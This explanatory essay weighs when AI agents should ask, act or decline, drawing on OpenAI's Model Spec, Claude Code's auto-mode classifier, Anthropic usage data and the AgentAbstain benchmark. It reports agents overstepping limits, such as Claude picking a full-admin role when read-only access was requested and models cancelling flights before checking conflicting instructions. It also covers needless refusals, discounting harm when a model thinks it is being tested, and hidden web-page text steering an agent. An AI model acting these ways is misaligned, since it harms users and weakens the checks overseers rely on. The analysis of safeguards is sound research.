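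Users may not catch wrong assumptions that often. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, people whose assistant had asked no questions accepted 39% of faulty recommendations. If users miss wrong assumptions as often, the user loses an average of 2.7 minutes when the assistant states its assumption. The side panel that Pu and colleagues tested helped people notice gaps in their instructions, but a single sentence in a long progress report is probably easier to overlook.

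With several versions, the user can choose between interpretations without describing what they want. They would have read one version anyway, so the only extra time is spent reading the others. For three versions to take less time than the 2-minute question, the user must be able to read each in less than a minute. That is realistic for a headline or a short email, but not for a large change to a program. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 59% of developers found it very or extremely demanding to understand and review code they had not written. The survey did not time them, but reading two extra versions of such code would almost certainly take longer than answering a typical question.

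Versions of a plan are shorter than versions of the finished work. In the forum thread *Cursor 3*, one user wrote that plans are often the most valuable result of multiple attempts at a problem, and complained that Cursor's feature for running several attempts didn't work in plan mode. Versions can replace a question only if they are based on different interpretations. For example, five plans that all assume calendar quarters don't help a user who wanted fiscal quarters.

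### Who pays, and when

The remaining options move the cost to another time or to someone other than the user:

| Option | What the user pays | When | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a question | time to answer | before the work | the answer is wrong or late |
| Show a preview | time to read it | before the work | the user misses the mistake |
| Act, with undo | time to undo and redo | afterwards, if the guess was wrong | harm spreads before anyone notices |
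| State an assumption | a glance, and some redoing if it is wrong | during the work | the user overlooks it |
| Produce several versions | time to read the extra ones | afterwards | none of them fits |
| Look up the answer | nothing, if the answer is right | – | the answer is out of date |
| Postpone and group questions | one interruption instead of several | later | the agent builds on wrong guesses |
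| Do only the clear part | a wait for the rest | later | the parts depend on each other |
| Decline | time to do the task | at once | the user loses help that would have been good |

Looking up the answer takes none of the user's attention. Cursor's agent searches the code before it plans, and an experimental Copilot feature from GitHub (2026) lets users search their chat history for what they worked on and the files they touched. An assistant could search the same records for a user's earlier choices.

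Suppose an assistant searches the records first, finds an answer half of the time, and asks the 2-minute question otherwise. Questions then take 1 minute on average. If a wrong answer from the records loses 30 minutes, the search is worthwhile as long as fewer than one in 15 of the answers it finds are wrong. Answers based on old preferences could easily be wrong more often than that.

Past approvals are especially poor evidence of what a user prefers. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference, so an assistant that learned from it could turn careless clicks into a rule. Yan mentions Janus, a system that turns one permission decision into a broader rule. The evaluation Yan cites used only simulated users, and even there a rule that suited one case did not always fit a later one. REVOIR's evidence that corrections can replace questions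 also comes mainly from simulated users.

Grouping questions reduces the time lost to interruptions. Suppose each question takes 2 minutes, of which 1.5 are spent switching attention and 0.5 answering. Four separate questions take 8 minutes, and four together take 3.5. If the agent works on its best guesses in the meantime, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong, it will have 0.8 misreadings to correct on average. Grouping therefore saves time overall if correcting each one takes less than about 5.6 minutes.

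This supports grouping questions over a short stretch of work, not saving them all until the end. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 participants preferred confirming an agent's work at points during the task to confirming it all at the end.

An agent can also do the clear part of a request before the user clarifies the rest. If someone asks for new tests and the removal of "the old ones", it can write the tests while it waits to hear which files to delete. VS Code's *Reviewing and controlling agent changes* describes a way for the user to reply without halting the work, by sending a message that the agent reads after its current step. Delaying the deletion is harmless if nobody needs it soon, but the approach fails if the new tests depend on which old ones remain.

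Declining leaves the whole task to the user, but for a very short task this can take the least of the user's time. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed prefers to carry out justified deletions personally. If deleting a folder by hand takes 1 minute and answering a question about it takes 2, the user saves time by deleting it. Developers make the same comparison before they involve an agent. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 59% said they work without one when doing the task themselves would be faster or easier, and 38% said they do so when guiding and correcting the agent would take more effort than the task.

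## Whether deployed assistants use thresholds

LookOut's users could set the probabilities at which it asked or acted. OpenAI and Anthropic describe in words when their assistants should ask or confirm. Anthropic has also published data on when its coding agent stops to ask.

### Four rules a product might follow

A product could decide when to ask the user by comparing estimated costs, as in the flight example, by using a confidence threshold, or by requiring confirmation for every action on a list. Its model could also have learned during training when to ask, in which case there is no explicit threshold to inspect.

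These rules lead to different choices. Suppose a user says "clean up my desktop" and asking a question costs $1. The assistant could sort the files into folders, move old screenshots to the recycle bin, or delete them permanently. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Action | Confidence | Cost if wrong | Comparing costs | Threshold of 0.9 | Confirm all deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort into folders | 0.60 | $2 | act | ask | act |
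| Move to the recycle bin | 0.95 | $5 | act | act | ask |
| Delete permanently | 0.95 | $500 | ask | act | ask |

A tester who knew the assistant's confidence could use these cases to tell the three explicit rules apart. A trained tendency could produce any of the three patterns, or change with the wording of the request. Products can also combine the rules, for example by letting the model decide when to ask what the user means while separate software enforces a list of forbidden actions.

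### Costs without numbers in OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. The 2024 version, outlined in OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, included the default "Ask clarifying questions when necessary". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists a later wording, "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate", as a guideline. Guidelines are the weakest of the Spec's instructions, and context alone can override them. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) gives the example of a user who overrides the guideline against swearing by asking for a realistic pirate. Similarly, a user who says "just get it done" could make an assistant less willing to ask, but the assistant has to judge how much less.

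The 2025 version also includes the desktop example, in which the assistant misunderstands and deletes all the files. To prevent this, OpenAI wants the assistant to work out "which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and goals" and ask as appropriate. It also wants the assistant to take extra care with actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending an email. Sensitivity to assumptions resembles the value of information, and reversibility is part of the error cost. These passages contain much of a cost comparison, but they give no numbers and do not mention the cost of interrupting the user.

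OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says agents should fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling side effects. OpenAI revised the Spec again on October 29, 2026. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the Spec advises the model to cover every interpretation of an ambiguous request if possible, and otherwise to ask for clarification as needed or offer a safer alternative. The model should also check with users who might regret a request on reflection, such as someone about to send an angry email. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports a new section on how past conversations and memories should inform the model's view of what the user wants. Such context could make the assistant confident enough that some questions become unnecessary.

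The revision changes how the model should treat error costs in two ways. Users can now explicitly override the principle on controlling side effects, which OpenAI had previously placed among the rules that nobody outside the company could override. The model must also treat side effects as real, even if the task looks like a test, unless explicitly told otherwise. If an agent has a 3% chance of having misread a request and a mistake would cost $500, the expected loss is $15, so it should ask a question that costs $5. The second change forbids the agent from discounting that loss because it thinks it may be in a simulation. If it put the chance of that at 90%, the discount would cut the expected loss to $1.50, and it would act without asking.

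"When appropriate" is compatible with many thresholds. One assistant could ask when the expected loss exceeds $1 and another only above $20, and both could claim to follow the Spec. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. Two examples with similar stakes, one where the model should ask and one where it should act, would locate the threshold better than many easy examples.

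The Spec is also better evidence of what OpenAI intends than of how its products behave. OpenAI acknowledges that the models in its products "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (KIberblick, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026). In March 2026, Guo and Wolfe released tests that measure how closely OpenAI's models follow the Spec.

### Claude Code's lists and its classifier

Anthropic's counterpart to the Model Spec is a constitution for Claude, which Mowshowitz describes as emphasizing character and virtue more than rules of action. In its study of Claude Code, Anthropic says that it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous. More explicit rules govern the separate decision of whether Claude Code may carry out a particular action.

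Claude Code's original system of permission prompts amounts to a long list of actions that need confirmation. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users could avoid the prompts by turning them all off or by running the agent in a sandbox, which isolates it from the rest of the computer but takes work to configure.

In auto mode, the reviewing model is a classifier meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its Claude apps for subscribers on several plans.

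The classifier's decision depends on what a command will affect as well as on the command itself. Before a Git command that could discard unsaved work, it checks whether any exists. It also checks whether code is going to a private or public location, because an upload that is routine to a private location can be a leak to a public one. In one incident inside Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. The classifier blocked the action because the role gave far more access than the person had requested.

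Any classifier that sorts actions into safe and unsafe needs a threshold. If a needless block loses the user one minute and a harmful action loses them 1,000, the classifier should block any action with more than about a 0.1% chance of harm. Anthropic publishes neither a threshold nor the costs it would be based on, so nobody outside the company can check whether its classifier in effect compares costs.

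In auto mode, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. These published limits count failures to make progress rather than measuring doubt about what the user wants. If the classifier wrongly blocked 1% of harmless actions at random, the chance of three wrong blocks in a row at any given point would be one in a million, and 20 wrong blocks would take about 2,000 actions on average. The limits therefore probably apply mostly when an agent keeps trying variations of a forbidden action.

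Some actions are off limits however confident the agent is. For example, Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve sending code or passwords to an outsider, so a user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

Anthropic also scores the harm from errors, but for reviewing sessions afterwards. A model graded sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, from 0 for a change that is easy to undo to 10 for irreversible harm to a whole company. Deleting rows from a live database scores 7. Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained an action at 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own modes, so other differences between the two groups of users could explain part of the gap. The software developer Simon Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constant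 approvals, but stresses that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment.

### When Claude Code stops to ask

Anthropic's February 2026 study measured how often Claude Code's training led it to ask for clarification. Across about 500,000 sessions, it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users also interrupted it more on complex tasks, but Claude's questions increased faster and were more frequent than the interruptions.

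Anthropic had Claude sort samples of both kinds of stop by their cause. The most common reasons were:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
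| To request passwords or access | 12% | The user wanted to take the next step | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | The requirements had changed | 5% |

Only 13% of Claude's stops were clearly about what the request meant, though many of the choices between approaches probably also depended on what the user preferred. The agent would have to ask for a missing password however confident it was.

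Anthropic suggests that the rise in questions with complexity shows some awareness of uncertainty, while cautioning that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. All four kinds of rule could produce the same rise:

- An agent that compares costs would ask more because a misreading wastes more work on a complex task.
- One with a confidence threshold would ask more because a complex request leaves more undecided.
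- One with a list would ask more because a complex task contains more of the listed actions.
- One that stopped at random after 2% of its actions would interrupt 10% of five-action tasks and 22% of twelve-action tasks, with no awareness of uncertainty at all.

A researcher would have to vary the stakes and keep everything else the same to tell these apart. Anthropic could approximate this with its logs by comparing responses to similarly vague requests to delete files from a temporary folder and from a live system.

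The study also does not report how often an answer changed what Claude did next, so it can't show whether the questions were worth asking. Suppose a wrong choice leads to ten minutes of rework. If users choose the approach Claude would have taken anyway 95% of the time, asking saves half a minute of rework on average, so it is worthwhile only if the user can decide in less than 30 seconds. If users choose a different approach 40% of the time, asking saves four minutes on average.

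The interruptions give a rough idea of how often a question might have helped. New users interrupted Claude in 5% of its turns (the stretches of work between user messages), and more experienced users in about 9%. If 32% of interruptions in both groups supplied missing context or corrections, users supplied them in about 2% to 3% of turns. This estimate leaves out mistakes that users noticed later or not at all, and some corrections may have concerned things Claude had no reason to doubt.

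### Experience and the move to acting first

The same study found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, so Anthropic concludes that they were still supervising the agent but had switched from approving actions beforehand to stepping in when something went wrong. REVOIR similarly favors acting first when the user can correct a mistake.

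The change may have other explanations. People who reach 750 sessions may always have been more comfortable with automation than people who gave up after ten. Claude Code also required manual approval by default at the time, so some of the change may come from users finding the setting they had wanted from the start. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more interruptions. The data come from late 2025 and early 2026, before auto mode became the default, so current figures are probably different.

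A later study suggests that Claude Code settles most details without asking. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 sessions and had a model list the meaningful decisions in each. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it, such as which files to change. Each user message led to about ten actions on average, with 12 for users whose messages showed expertise in the task and five for novices.

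An expert's precise instructions leave fewer interpretations open, so an assistant using a cost model would have less reason to ask. But the measure of expertise included how precise the instructions were, and experts may just assign larger tasks. The number of actions per message is therefore weak evidence of how confident Claude was, or how confident it had to be before acting.

### AgentAbstain and the ability to hold back

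*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can distinguish situations where they should act from ones where they should not, using 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail, which gives the agent a reason to hold back in one of them. In one example, a user wants a briefing based on the approved 2024 version of a policy document. The file's own data give the version as 2024, but the official registry lists 2025, so the agent should refuse or ask for clarification instead of writing the briefing.

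The changes fall into eight categories, including missing details, ambiguous actions, high stakes and tools that fail. For tasks that change something, such as sending an email, a program checks whether the agent took the critical action. GPT-5.4 judges whether the agent refuses or asks a question in its final message. The main score is the share of pairs in which the agent handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. An agent that acted at random would score at most 25%.

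| Model | Missing detail | Ambiguous action | High stakes | All eight categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 33% | 53% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | 50% | 48% | 59.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58% | 37% | 49% | 53.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 61% | 33% | 43% | 52.5% |
| GLM-5 | 49% | 53% | 45% | 47.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 43% | 7% | 36.9% |

The 17 models averaged 45.7%. Each category has only 30 to 39 pairs, and each model attempted every task once, so differences of a few points within a category could be due to chance. The test does not include later models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It gives a flat refusal the same credit as a good question, so an agent can score high without asking good questions.

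Models acted correctly in 80.6% of the tasks where they should act and held back in 59.1% of those where they should not. If success on the two tasks in a pair were independent, the average score would be about 0.806 × 0.591 = 47.6%, close to the actual 45.7%. Liu and colleagues also found that, within individual models, success at acting was nearly unrelated, or slightly negatively related, to success at holding back on the same pair. A more capable agent is therefore not necessarily better at holding back.

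The results give some evidence that the agents do not weigh stakes. If they did, they should refuse or ask more often when a task involves a change than when the user only wants a report, because a wrong report is usually easier to discard. They refused or asked in 63% of tasks that involved a change and 62% of those that did not. This comparison is imperfect because the two groups contained different tasks and someone who acts on a wrong report may also lose a lot. The high-stakes category is a more direct test, and the best model handled only 53% of its pairs correctly.

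In the tasks where the reason to hold back appeared only during the work, 74% of the failures came after the agent had already seen that reason in a tool result. Other agents acted before checking. For example, seven models cancelled a flight and only then reported that the user's rebooking instructions contradicted each other. They could have avoided this by checking the new flight first, which would have required nothing from the user.

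### How the costs change the ranking

The main score treats a needless refusal and a wrongful action as equally bad, so the two leading models scored nearly the same even though they behaved differently. Gemini 3.1 Pro acted correctly 90.5% of the time and held back correctly 65.4% of the time. For Claude Opus 4.7, the rates were 76.5% and 79.0%, respectively.

Suppose that an agent should hold back in one task out of ten, and that wrongly stopping costs the user $1. If a wrongful action costs L, the average cost per task is

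Gemini: 0.9 × 0.095 × $1 + 0.1 × 0.346 × L

Opus: 0.9 × 0.235 × $1 + 0.1 × 0.210 × L

The two are equal when L is about $9.30. A user whose mistakes cost $2 should prefer Gemini, and one whose mistakes cost $100 should prefer Opus. A company that chooses an assistant by the main score alone would miss this difference. This calculation treats every failure to act as a needless stop, although some may have had other causes.

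An assistant's behavior can also change between versions without anyone choosing a new threshold. In Liu and colleagues' comparison of successive models, the Claude and Gemini families improved mainly in how reliably they held back, by 13 and 22 percentage points respectively. The GPT-5 and DeepSeek families became better at acting but worse at holding back.

### The case for explicit thresholds

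If an assistant records the numbers behind each decision, its designer can find out why a decision went wrong. Suppose the assistant deletes a folder after estimating a 1% chance of error and a $20 cost if it is wrong, which gives an expected loss of $0.20. If the folder had no backup and was worth $2,000, the true expected loss was $20, and the designer knows that the cost estimate needs fixing. If the assistant instead acted on a tendency learned in training, the designer has only the model's own explanation, which is unreliable.

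Explicit thresholds would also give users finer control than they have now. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off. Users reject 3% of prompts when the checks are on. If each prompt takes five seconds and every rejection prevents a harmful action, the prompts are worth having when the average rejected action would be worse for the user than losing about 2.8 minutes. Someone who turns the checks off may still think some mistakes would be worse than that. They may want prompts for a live database but not for a test folder, and a single switch doesn't let them choose this.

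A written rule also makes an assistant's behavior easier to predict. OpenAI gives this as a reason for including defaults in its Model Spec. It says a model could in theory derive some of the answers from broader principles, but this would be impractical and make its behavior harder to predict. The argument supports publishing a threshold and counts against an assistant that recalculates every cost from scratch, because small changes in its estimates could make it ask about a request one day and act on the same request the next.

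### The case against

The calculation depends on accurate probabilities, and the coding models that Kaddour and colleagues tested greatly overestimated their chances of success. AgentAbstain shows a more basic problem, which is that an agent can see a conflicting record and not recognize it as a reason for doubt. Its confidence then stays high, so a confidence threshold will not make it ask. A rule such as "check the registry before using a document" could prevent the mistake without a probability estimate.

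Designers often invent the costs. One might set the cost of a wrong email at $20 only because the program requires a number. If the chance of error is 3% and asking the user costs $1, the assistant would send the email, but it would ask first if the cost of a wrong email were set at $50. The designer may have no evidence for choosing between those figures. A simple rule such as "ask before emailing people outside the company" might work better than a threshold calculated from invented costs.

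Users can also choose settings they don't fully understand. Almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version have written a rule that lets the agent run certain commands without approval. Anthropic found that 43% of users have rules allowing any program in a language such as Python, which in practice permits nearly any command. Some of them probably thought they were allowing something much narrower. Auto mode sets such broad rules aside, which takes away some of the user's control to protect them. A threshold of $50 might be just as easy to misunderstand, since the user would have to know how the assistant values a lost file.

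Finally, an attacker could exploit a rule that depends on estimates. Text hidden in a web page might lead the agent to classify a deletion as reversible, which lowers the estimated cost of an error and removes the reason to ask. A ban enforced by separate software does not have this weakness. Bans are therefore better suited to preventing rare disasters, and cost estimates to frequent decisions whose results the designer can measure.

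A company could give users much of the benefit of an explicit threshold by measuring the one its model already follows. It could repeat the same ambiguous instruction to delete some files, vary the stated value of the files from $5 to $5,000, and record how often the assistant asks at each value. The value at which it asks half the time is its threshold for that request. Repeating the test with a user who is in a meeting would show whether the threshold rises when an interruption is more disruptive. Running it on each new model would show whether an update changed how readily the assistant asks.
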